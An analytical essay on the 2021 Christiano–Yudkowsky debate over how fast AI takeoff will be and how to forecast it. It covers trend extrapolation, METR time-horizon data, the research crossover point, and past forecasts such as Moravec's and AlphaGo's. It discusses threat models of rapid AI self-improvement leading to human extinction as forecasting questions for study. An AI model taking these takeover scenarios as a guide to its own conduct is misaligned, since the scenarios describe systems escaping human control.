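# Trend extrapolation and deep causal models as ways of forecasting AI takeoff

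## The 2021 dispute and what it was about

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. People who worry about the risks of AI have argued for years about how long takeoff will last and what the world will look like just before it. Governments and researchers would have a chance to see it coming if it lasted years and weaker systems upended the economy first, but probably not if it lasted days and followed a period in which little seemed to change.

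In the autumn of 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in a series of recorded chats and found that they also disagreed about how to forecast it. Christiano extended measured trends and offered bets on the next few years. Yudkowsky reasoned from a model of what intelligence is and how it grows. He thought he could infer a lot from it about where AI ends up, but very little about how it gets there.

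### The people and the conversations

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. He later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, which MIRI announced as an attempt to raise the alarm about superintelligent AI. In 2008 he debated the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected smooth and piecemeal progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the 2021 dispute on Astral Codex Ten, says the "gradualist torch" passed from Hanson to Christiano.

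Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He had left the AI company OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. His blog essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) started the argument. Ajeya Cotra, who joined the two men for part of the exchange, worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She had drafted a long report that used comparisons with biology to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, and had explained it that May in the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). In the chats she often restated one man's view so that the other could answer it.

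On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky had been debating alignment with another researcher, Richard Ngo, who asked him to respond to Christiano's essay. Shortly before 5 p.m., according to the chat log, Yudkowsky began posting long, exasperated comments on it section by section. Christiano joined at 10:15 p.m., and the two continued until after midnight. MIRI's index (2021) dates their later conversations as follows.

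| 2021 | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky and Christiano | Commentary on "Takeoff speeds", then live debate |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky | What each model predicts, styles of forecasting, computing power against new designs |
| 21–22 September | Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky | Extending trends, AI's economic effects |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky | Why early prototypes might matter little, concrete predictions |
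| 23 September – 2 October | A larger group | Rules of thumb for forecasting technology |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano and Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions, the evolution of human intelligence |

Bensinger (2021) edited the logs but deliberately left them raw, and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI (2021) published the first discussion with Cotra on 25 November. By then Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing again in the comment threads. There they finally found an event on which their odds clearly differed, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

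### Two pictures of takeoff

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff that runs over years, with weaker systems already having very large effects. In the essay he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI first. That version would transform the world almost as much, so the extremely capable AI would arrive in a world already in upheaval. In the September debate he added a mechanism. AI gets steadily more useful at each kind of work, including AI research, until it reaches a crossover point where it contributes as much as humans do. Progress then accelerates from its existing pace. If AI output had been doubling every year, the next doublings might take six months and then three. Christiano grants that big jumps happen, but he thinks they happen mostly where few people have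 been working, and he expects investment in AI to run into the trillions of dollars before the end.

As a test of his view, Christiano predicts that world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He likewise expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano put the actual rate in 2021 at 3 to 4%, which would double output in roughly two decades, so even a four-year doubling would be unprecedented in modern economic history.

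A simple case from *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that the test depends on how fast AI output is growing when it becomes a significant share of total output. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about one eightieth of what people did, and the total was about one unit, or slightly less after accounting for ordinary growth. Output had therefore already doubled over those four years, and Christiano is right. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling comes as it goes from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times human output. Over the previous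 four years, total output had grown by only that eighth, plus ordinary growth. Christiano would then be wrong, even though AI output grew along a smooth exponential in both cases.

Christiano called his view "slow" takeoff, but "gradual" describes it better. On the scale that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts describes it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Christiano's takeoff would last a few years, so it would count as moderate.

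Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, lasting hours to months, with little large-scale economic effect beforehand. His main expectation, recorded in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. This is partly because he thinks most improvements don't make it into the economy. For example, people can already design a vaccine in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. He also believes that intelligence has a "core of generality", a mechanism that, once present, makes a mind competent across very many domains at once. His favourite evidence is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny difference in design determines whether the reaction dies away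 or keeps growing. It dies away if each neutron releases 0.999 further neutrons on average, and keeps growing at 1.001. He therefore thinks the AI that ends the world might be a laboratory prototype that nobody has yet sold, and he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of the economy would come first.

The two views overlap on how long AI might take to go from subhuman to superhuman. In the log of the September talk between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for this step, and that Christiano expected it to take about a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours. He said an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence in two hours must come after one that could do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed, but disputed that the slower system must come more than two years earlier.

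Cotra restated the disagreement in terms of how long an AI system would need, with no human help, to improve itself to superintelligence. A primitive system would never get there. Yudkowsky expects that as AI advances, the time needed will drop from "never" to something quite short. Christiano expects it to drop to a very long time and then keep shrinking, perhaps by half each year, so that for a long while people improve AI faster than AI improves itself. Christiano said this was probably the main important disagreement.

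The danger of AI was a separate question. Yudkowsky replied to several of the gradual scenarios by saying that everyone still dies. Christiano thought the basic reason to fear misaligned AI had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed.

### The dispute about method

*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past measurements of a quantity and extending it. For example, a father who marks his daughter's height on a door frame every birthday can guess next year's height from the spacing of the last few marks, and he will usually be close. A *deep model* describes underlying causes, and forecasters use it partly to predict when past trends will stop holding. The girl's doctor, who knows how bones mature, can predict that her growth will slow and then stop in her late teens, even if the marks don't show any slowing yet.

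The other two terms describe what a forecaster claims, regardless of method. An *endpoint prediction* is a claim about where a process will end, without specifying when or how it will get there. For example, an ice cube on a warm kitchen counter will become a puddle. A *near-term prediction*, in the case of AI, is one that people can check within a few years and before takeoff. For the ice cube, a similar prediction would be that half of it will melt in twenty minutes, which someone with a watch could soon check.

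Yudkowsky and Christiano both used trends and causal arguments. Yudkowsky said that he extrapolates trends in straight lines when he has to guess about the next few years. Christiano's confidence in his extrapolations rests on a causal story, in which competition and heavy spending use up the easy gains and leave progress smooth. Yudkowsky complained mainly that the essay treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it. They disagreed about what to do when a trend and a causal argument point to different futures, and about what a forecaster owes the audience before the outcome is known.

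The dispute began with Yudkowsky's remark that the sort of person persuaded by Christiano's essay gets caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo (a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat a world-class Go player in 2016), GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins). Christiano objected that none of these had surprised him much, and that anyone who makes such a charge must be predicting something. If Yudkowsky wanted to claim later that he had been right, Christiano said, he had "to be able to say something in advance".

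Yudkowsky replied that his more confident statements were about what happens once AI has, in his metaphor, risen out of the atmosphere and the turbulence has died down. A week later he said, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days." In the comment threads he described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", which is hard to bet on because for years it looks like everyone else's. Cotra argued that since he disagreed strongly with other forecasters about the end, he must also disagree with them about something earlier. He offered only a little on this, for instance that AI would pass through the human range of ability faster with each new narrow task. He mostly replied that Christiano, who thought the world orderly, should be the one to publish narrow predictions and take credit when they came true. He also distrusted the credit that trend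 forecasters give themselves afterwards, since someone can always look back and find a trend line that matches what happened.

Christiano is right about the track record. The claim that extrapolators keep being surprised is about ordinary events before takeoff, so Yudkowsky could not rely on it while declining to name the next surprise. The demand that he name one has less force against his beliefs about the end, since one can know that ice melts without knowing which corner will melt first. Christiano more or less conceded this on the first night, when he said he could accept a disagreement with no observable consequences beforehand, provided Yudkowsky did not then claim credit for great predictions.

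Unlike melting ice, an AI takeoff has never been observed. If the years before takeoff look the same on both accounts, outsiders can judge the accounts only by their arguments, and would learn which was right too late to use the knowledge. This raises the question of whether a forecaster who declines to predict the near term can still expect to be believed about takeoff itself.

Judging between the two men requires knowing how to forecast AI from past measurements and how such forecasts go wrong. It also requires knowing how to build a causal model, and what a model of the endpoint implies about the years before it. Another question is whether there are events on which the two would give different odds and both accept a bet, and how much it should count against one of them if he declines. Some of these questions now have factual answers, because the Olympiad bet has come due and five years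 of events bear on their other claims from 2021. The hardest question to settle from their track records is whether being right about those five years is a reason to trust someone about what comes after them.

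## How to forecast AI by extending a trend

Christiano never wrote his method down as a recipe in the 2021 chats, but his answers to Yudkowsky add up to one:

1. Choose a quantity that people are working hard to improve. A forecaster can fix a task and track how much computing power AI needs to do it, or fix the budget and track the quality of the results or the revenue they bring in.
2. Relate the quantity to effort, meaning money, computing power and researchers. Christiano expected that a jump like AlphaGo's would look smoother plotted against spending than against the calendar.
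3. Project the effort. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected it to grow enormously.
4. Extend the curve, assuming that the quantity keeps responding to effort as it did before.
5. Find the crossover point, where AI contributes as much to the task as people do. For takeoff, the task that matters is AI research.
6. Estimate how long AI takes at that point to become twice as useful. That gives the speed of takeoff. Christiano's guess was about a year.

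One of Christiano's examples was ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. The computing power needed to train a program to a fixed score on it had been taking a little over a year to halve. He thought one could draw a similar graph for the computing power needed to build an AI that takes off by itself, and guessed that this figure would fall by less than half each year.

Yudkowsky questioned the first step, asking of AI progress in general, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a feeling that things went faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but admitted he couldn't say what "things" were. Christiano replied that measuring progress within one domain is easy enough, but that the hard part may be combining many tasks into a number anyone cares about.

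### From the crossover to takeoff

In Christiano's series, AI's output doubles every year while humans do the research, then in six months and then in three months once AI takes over. At the crossover, AI does as much of the research as people do, so research goes twice as fast. After that, each doubling of AI's output also doubles the speed of the research that produces the next one.

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds twelve months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would have taken people ten years but now fit into one. The same holds for any starting pace, so takeoff lasts about as long as a single doubling took just before AI got involved. This is why Christiano's last step requires only the doubling time.

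The change of pace can be gradual. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the human contribution plus the AI contribution, and people alone would still manage one doubling a year. As AI's contribution doubles five times, from an eighth of the human contribution to four times it, the doublings take about 10, 9, 7, 5 and 3 months. The two contributions are equal after the third doubling, so anyone measuring carefully would see progress speed up over the two years before this crossover. After that, the remaining doublings again add up to one year.

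Both calculations assume that improvements don't get harder to find. If each doubling after the crossover took four fifths as long as the one before, instead of half, the same stretch would take two and a half years. In this scenario, AI replaces researchers without having affected the physical economy first. Christiano presented it as the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, but he thought it unlikely and expected people and AI together to outpace AI alone.

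He used similar reasoning to argue that a system able to take off in a day would come years after one that needed a month. If the time needed halves every year, as he guessed, going from thirty days to one takes about five years, so the slower system would finish its month of self-improvement long before anyone built the faster one. Christiano thought AI-driven progress should overtake human-driven progress when the two are equally fast, and saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He thought human culture had also overtaken biological evolution when their speeds were about equal. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in hominid history that had happened.

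Christiano allowed for exceptions. He thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day began to. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending had totalled $100 billion in all of history and then jumped to $1 trillion in a single year.

### Why the curve should keep its shape

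A forecaster who extends the curve to the crossover needs a reason to think it won't bend or jump on the way. In Christiano's account, the reason is how technologies mature. A technology begins as an "innovation", when few people work on it, they have little money, and large gains are easy to find. If it proves valuable, it attracts money and people and becomes an "industry". By then many teams have tried the easy improvements, so further progress comes from a large number of small ones, which together make it smooth.

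The story rests on two beliefs. Christiano called it a strong empirical fact that achieving anything big takes a lot of work, and he was slightly less sure that bigger rewards draw in more workers. He accepted that a team may go from failure to success overnight when it learns a missing trick, but he thought such a team was usually catching up with leading projects that already knew the trick. In 2021 he thought deep learning was becoming a stereotypical industry, in which big surprises were getting rarer and a new idea was increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size.

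Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who joined the group discussion, gave a narrower version in the comments. He wrote that a metric will grow fairly continuously when people put a lot of effort into improving it. The more effort they put in, the more reliably the trend will continue, provided that the effort also stays on trend. To apply this to AI, Shah also had to predict that people would work hard on making AI powerful, and on automating AI research, before any AI could change the course of the world by itself. He based this prediction on what AI researchers were already trying to do.

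Shah's version of the rule shows a weakness in Christiano's argument. Christiano cares most about the trend in how long an AI would need to take off unaided, but he said nobody was trying to build such an AI in 2021, because it would have been uselessly slow. The rule therefore gave little reason to trust that trend. It gives more reason now, because companies have since tried to automate AI research with systems that were still mediocre at it.

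Another commenter was willing to bet against the rule in ageing research. If the major diseases of old age share one cause, fixing it could lengthen the lives of mice in a single jump, no matter how hard people had been working on the problem. Yudkowsky's core of generality would be a shared cause of this kind.

### Secrets in thinly funded places

Yudkowsky also objected that money spent on a field may not reach the part that matters. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something important that people could find out but hardly anyone knows. When the Wright brothers built their flying machine in 1903, most of the world's transport spending went to trains, ships and cars, and very little went to flight. Likewise, the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research.

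Yudkowsky read Christiano's view as implying that nobody will spend $1 billion on computing power for the real path to general intelligence before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such thoroughness. He thought the decisive prototype might be developed outside the mainstream even while a trillion dollars was going into AI.

Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer had little effect on the world. Aeroplanes needed years of improvement before they mattered, and they became an industry during that time. Few people were working on them partly because the early ones would be worth so little. For his forecast to fail, a prototype from a neglected field would have to have an enormous impact right away, and he asked for an example other than nuclear weapons. Even the bomb seemed to him a much milder case than what Yudkowsky expected of AI. The bomb took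 years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky answered that he expects AI to be different, and that he would worry about it far less if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons.

I don't think Christiano needs to make such a concession about past technologies, where secrets usually took long enough to become important that others could join in.

 

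We can't tell from that history whether a general intelligence would need years of improvement, as the aeroplane did. Anyone persuaded by Yudkowsky's causal argument will think it wouldn't. If they're right, a part of the field with little funding could matter a great deal.

### The measures in use now

The best-known answer to Yudkowsky's question about the vertical axis comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks while being timed, and has the AI attempt the tasks too. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the AI's chance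 of success from how long a task takes people, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks in terms of human working time, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

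Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. If the best model's horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will double 2.8 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 6.9. The best model in late November 2026 should therefore have a horizon of roughly 2,200 minutes, or 37 hours.

If the true doubling time is 107 days, the answer rises to 57 hours, and if it is 161 days it falls to 26. The starting point is even less certain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Treating the two errors as independent, and combining them on a logarithmic scale, gives a range of about 18 to 93 hours. This is only approximate, because both errors depend partly on the same tasks. The choice of which years to fit matters just as much:

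| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | Forecast for late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is very close to the extrapolated 37 hours. The reported doubling time was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, slightly shorter than in the trend used here. Extrapolation did well over this year, though its range included any result between about two and twelve eight-hour days.

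The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed its tasks. An earlier change, in January, had raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Long tasks are the main difficulty. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's figures for GPT-4 in 2023 are around 3.5 minutes, so the trend since then includes this easy stretch and may make later progress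 look easier to predict than it is.

The research group Epoch AI measures AI progress using benchmark scores rather than the time humans take to do tasks. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single score built from nearly 40 benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on *C* − *D* and on how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score about 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the scale can keep rising after models master the easier ones.

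Ho and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the capabilities without using dates or computing power, then compared them with both. This let them forecast future scores and estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Christiano had guessed less than twofold for his graphs in 2021. They also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the test assumed a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more continuous. Christiano's crossover, for example, would be continuous.

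### Locating the crossover

The crossover is the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress that people would manage alone. It depends on how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI, while time horizons and capability scores track only what AI can do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on a capability index called AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused the whole acceleration, Anthropic had nearly reached the crossover.

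METR thought that AI probably caused much of the speedup, but had no decisive evidence. Progress can speed up for other reasons. In 2024, when AI was probably little help to researchers, the rate of progress on Epoch's index had already nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That may have been because companies were scaling up new training methods from a small base.

The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower figure. It estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and progress also depends on computing power and data. On these figures, AI contributes 15 to 20% as much as people do, so its contribution would have to double between two and three times to reach the crossover.

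Poor judgment may hold AI back for longer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to test is part of AI research, but METR's older tasks, which computers can score automatically, involve few such decisions.

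*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

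The doubling time at the crossover is also uncertain. Efficiency that grows sixfold a year doubles about every four and a half months, and METR's horizon doubles in under four. If either measured AI's usefulness to research, the calculation that gave Christiano a one-year takeoff would now give four or five months. Neither measures it directly, since a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful, and the efficiency gains came while companies were spending more and more on research. Still, someone could use Christiano's method, assume smooth growth throughout, and forecast a takeoff of months.

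## How a trend forecast goes wrong

A trend forecast of takeoff combines a measured curve with an unmeasured judgment, such as that a longer time horizon makes AI proportionally more useful to research. The judgment can be wrong even if the curve is right. Forecasters can also choose a curve after they know which one gives the answer they like, or disagree about a result that neither side had forecast. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about examples of all three problems.

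### Moravec's computers and Kurzweil's brains

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a machine would need 10 teraops, or ten trillion operations per second, to match a human mind. He based this estimate on the computing needed to duplicate the work of the retina. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing. If the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030.

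In the September log of Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gave Moravec's forecasts as an example of extrapolation working well and then failing. He thought Moravec had predicted computer chips superbly but was completely wrong about the one thing he tried to derive from them, the arrival of human-equivalent AI in about 2010 or 2012. Yudkowsky attributed the error to a second curve, progress in AI algorithms, which interacted with the hardware curve and which Moravec knew nothing about and left out.

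Christiano remembered a date of about 2030, and Cotra found a graph in a later article by Moravec that pointed to about 2025. They checked the book during the chat. Its sentence about the two machines gives dates for affordable hardware, not for AI. Elsewhere in the book, Moravec predicts "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Yudkowsky still thought Moravec was implying AI on a supercomputer by 2010, and guessed that he himself had dismissed the later date when he first read the book. Cotra replied that Moravec wanted readers to focus on the cheap machine, because researchers need hardware they can experiment with.

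Christiano and Cotra had the better interpretation, but Yudkowsky kept the earlier date. In Yudkowsky's December 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary Moravec predicts that strong AI will arrive in "2010 or thereabouts".

As of 2026, the hardware forecast looks too cautious. Sony's PlayStation 5 performs about ten trillion operations per second and went on sale in 2020 for $500, so the computer Moravec forecast was available ten years early at half the price. His 2028 date for AI also looks good. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a recent Astral Codex Ten essay, describes a debate in which most estimates for human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, which puts 2028 at the early end.

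The reasoning behind the date looks worse. If ten teraops in a cheap machine had been enough, game consoles would be running human-equivalent AI by now. The systems that can finish a week of human work run in data centres, on far more powerful hardware. Moravec underestimated how much computing AI would need, but he also thought computing would have to become very cheap first, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Christiano suspected something like this in 2021. He couldn't see why the price of a personal computer should matter, and thought the method gave a reasonable answer only if one strange assumption made up for another. Yudkowsky was therefore right that Moravec's inference was flawed, although he was wrong about the date.

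The weak point in Moravec's forecast was visible in 1988, because he had decades of data on computing per dollar but none on how much computing a mind requires. A forecaster in that position can at least estimate the requirement separately and check how much the forecast depends on it. On Moravec's graph, the price of computing falls a hundredfold in about ten years and ten-thousandfold in about twenty. If the brain needs a hundred times more computing than he thought, the forecast date is about a decade later, and if it needs ten thousand times more, about two decades later. His forecast should therefore have given a range of decades.

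Yudkowsky had a harsher complaint about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil extended the trend in chips to predict that computing power equal to a human brain's would cost $1 million in 2025, $1,000 in 2035 and $1 in 2045. When Yudkowsky asked whether machine superintelligence might shift the graph, Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep it on trend.

On these figures the price keeps halving every year, even after machines can outthink the engineers who design the chips. Yudkowsky called this "sheer graph-worship". He thought Kurzweil had missed that the curve on a graph is produced by underlying causes and is less stable than they are. When the causes change, the curve can stop holding, as the Phillips curve relating inflation to unemployment did in the 1970s.

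The charge applies much less to Christiano. He predicts that the trend will change at a crossover point, which he names in advance, and he gives a reason that others can dispute. Yudkowsky admitted that Kurzweil's answer was sillier than anything he was hearing from his opponents in 2021, though he saw some of the same fault in Hanson's side of the 2008 debate.

### How far AlphaGo was ahead of its trend

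AlphaGo was Yudkowsky's main example of a trend break, a result far above what the earlier trend implied. In the first log, a discussion with Christiano, he argued that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance". Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump and tried to measure it.

Go players often measure the gap in strength between two players by the number of extra stones the weaker one needs on the board at the start to make the game even. The other common measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. A player who is *d* points ahead should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. A 200-point lead therefore gives an expected score of about 75%, according to *truth from zero* (2017). DeepMind equated one stone with 230 points, which gives about 79%.

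Christiano measured the strength of Go programs in handicap stones. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and in 2012 the best were at amateur fourth or fifth dan, a strong club level. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 was four or five stones stronger than that. One of those stones came from extra computing power, so this version was roughly on trend. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, was another eight stones stronger. (Christiano called it AlphaZero, the name of a successor that also plays chess.) He first guessed that it was six years ahead of the trend, and said he would grant about five.

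Yudkowsky distrusted the unit of measurement, worrying that somebody had tried out measures in hindsight until one "made things look predictable again". He asked what the history of chess programs would look like measured in pawn handicaps. In Go, getting from fifth-dan amateur to the top professional rank in four years seemed to him a huge leap.

Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by a stone he only meant a fixed number of Elo points. He then redid the calculation in Elo, and the result was worse for him:

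1. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.
2. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress.
3. It had taken five years, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead.
4. At least two of those years came from better hardware, and ratings from self-play exaggerate the gaps between very strong programs. That left seven to nine.

His best guess, all things considered, was ten years, and he agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

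The deduction for hardware may be too large for the later versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had used 48. AlphaGo Zero still beat that version 100 games to 0.

Yudkowsky was right that the choice of unit matters. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, plots the history in stones, so it has to assume that one stone means the same at every level of play. It also counts a professional grade as only a third of a stone, so the whole professional ladder, where AlphaGo made its most famous gains, spans less than three stones.

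Extrapolating the old trend gives different dates for when Go programs would have matched the best humans. *Computer Go* reports that the program Zen beat a top-ranked professional in 2012 with a four-stone handicap. If programs had gained one stone a year, they would have caught up in 2016. On the Elo scale, AlphaGo Zero was over 1,500 points above the best humans, so they were at most 1,700 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, programs would have caught up by about 2020. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* in 2014 that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade.

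| Basis of the forecast | Programs match the best humans in | How early AlphaGo was in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap game against a professional | 2016 | On time |
| Elo ratings | About 2020 | About 4 years |
| Bostrom's forecast, made in 2014 | About 2024 | About 8 years |

The handicap figure is the weakest, since it is based on one opponent who was well past his best years. Yudkowsky also suspected that the 2012 programs had earned their amateur ranks under narrow conditions, and there is some evidence for this. Zen reached fifth dan on a Go server in games played at 15 seconds a move, a pace that suits computers. If the 2012 programs were weaker than their ranks suggested, AlphaGo's improvement over them was larger.

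Bostrom's forecast deserves the most weight here because he published it before anybody knew the answer. It is also the one that makes AlphaGo look most surprising. When the choice between reasonable measures can move an estimate by eight years, the only real protection is to use a measure that someone named in advance. Yudkowsky complained that "trend lines permit anything", and imagined a survivor of the end of the world drawing a curve through the last three years of data and nodding sagely. Someone who wants to find a discontinuity has just as much freedom to look for a graph that contains one, so the same rule applies to them.

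Christiano also attributed the jump to effort, since very few people had worked on computer Go and DeepMind put far more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had put into a Go program before. But to use effort to forecast AlphaGo in 2014, someone would have had to predict that a rich company was about to take up Go. Christiano said the result was easy to predict after an earlier paper on neural networks that play Go. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said so at the time, which would have impressed Yudkowsky, and Christiano offered to search his old comments.

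### What forecasters expected before the match

Yudkowsky also said, from memory, that superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He had agreed with them, and he took AlphaGo's victory as a sign that they forecast poorly when AI improves suddenly.

A reader of the log looked up the forecasts for 8 March 2016, the day before the first game. Forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match, and those on Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98% from 571 people, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo had won the first two games. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 (Hassabis, *AlphaGo's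 ultimate challenge*, 2016).

Yudkowsky replied that anybody can forecast on these sites and that he had meant superforecasters. He linked to comments on Good Judgment Open by one he thought he might have read at the time. This superforecaster had put AlphaGo's chances at 10% and then 5%, and ranked the forecast among his five most confident out of about fifty. He reasoned that Fan Hui would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had taken two games off AlphaGo. He added that chess programs had needed nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating the world champion, while DeepMind had five months. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind had chosen the date and put up a $1 million prize, which it would hardly have done with a 5% chance of winning, but the superforecaster didn't want to read too much into that.

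His mistake is a good example of extending the wrong trend. He took the slow pace of progress in chess and applied it to a program that was improving by a new method. But he was only one forecaster, and he told the other commenter that his recent scores had been awful. His forecast doesn't show that superforecasters as a group put AlphaGo's chances at 20%, and the crowd figures show that plenty of ordinary forecasters expected it to win.

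Most of the surprise had come earlier, in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui the previous October. Silver (2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, described this as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) recalls that forecasters' probability of a program beating a professional rose from 30% before the news to 90% after. Metaculus' *ai beats professional go players* (2015) covered only 2016, so someone could have answered 30% while thinking the breakthrough was two or three years away. The update was still large and supports Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo surprised people, although his story about superforecasters is inaccurate as he told it.

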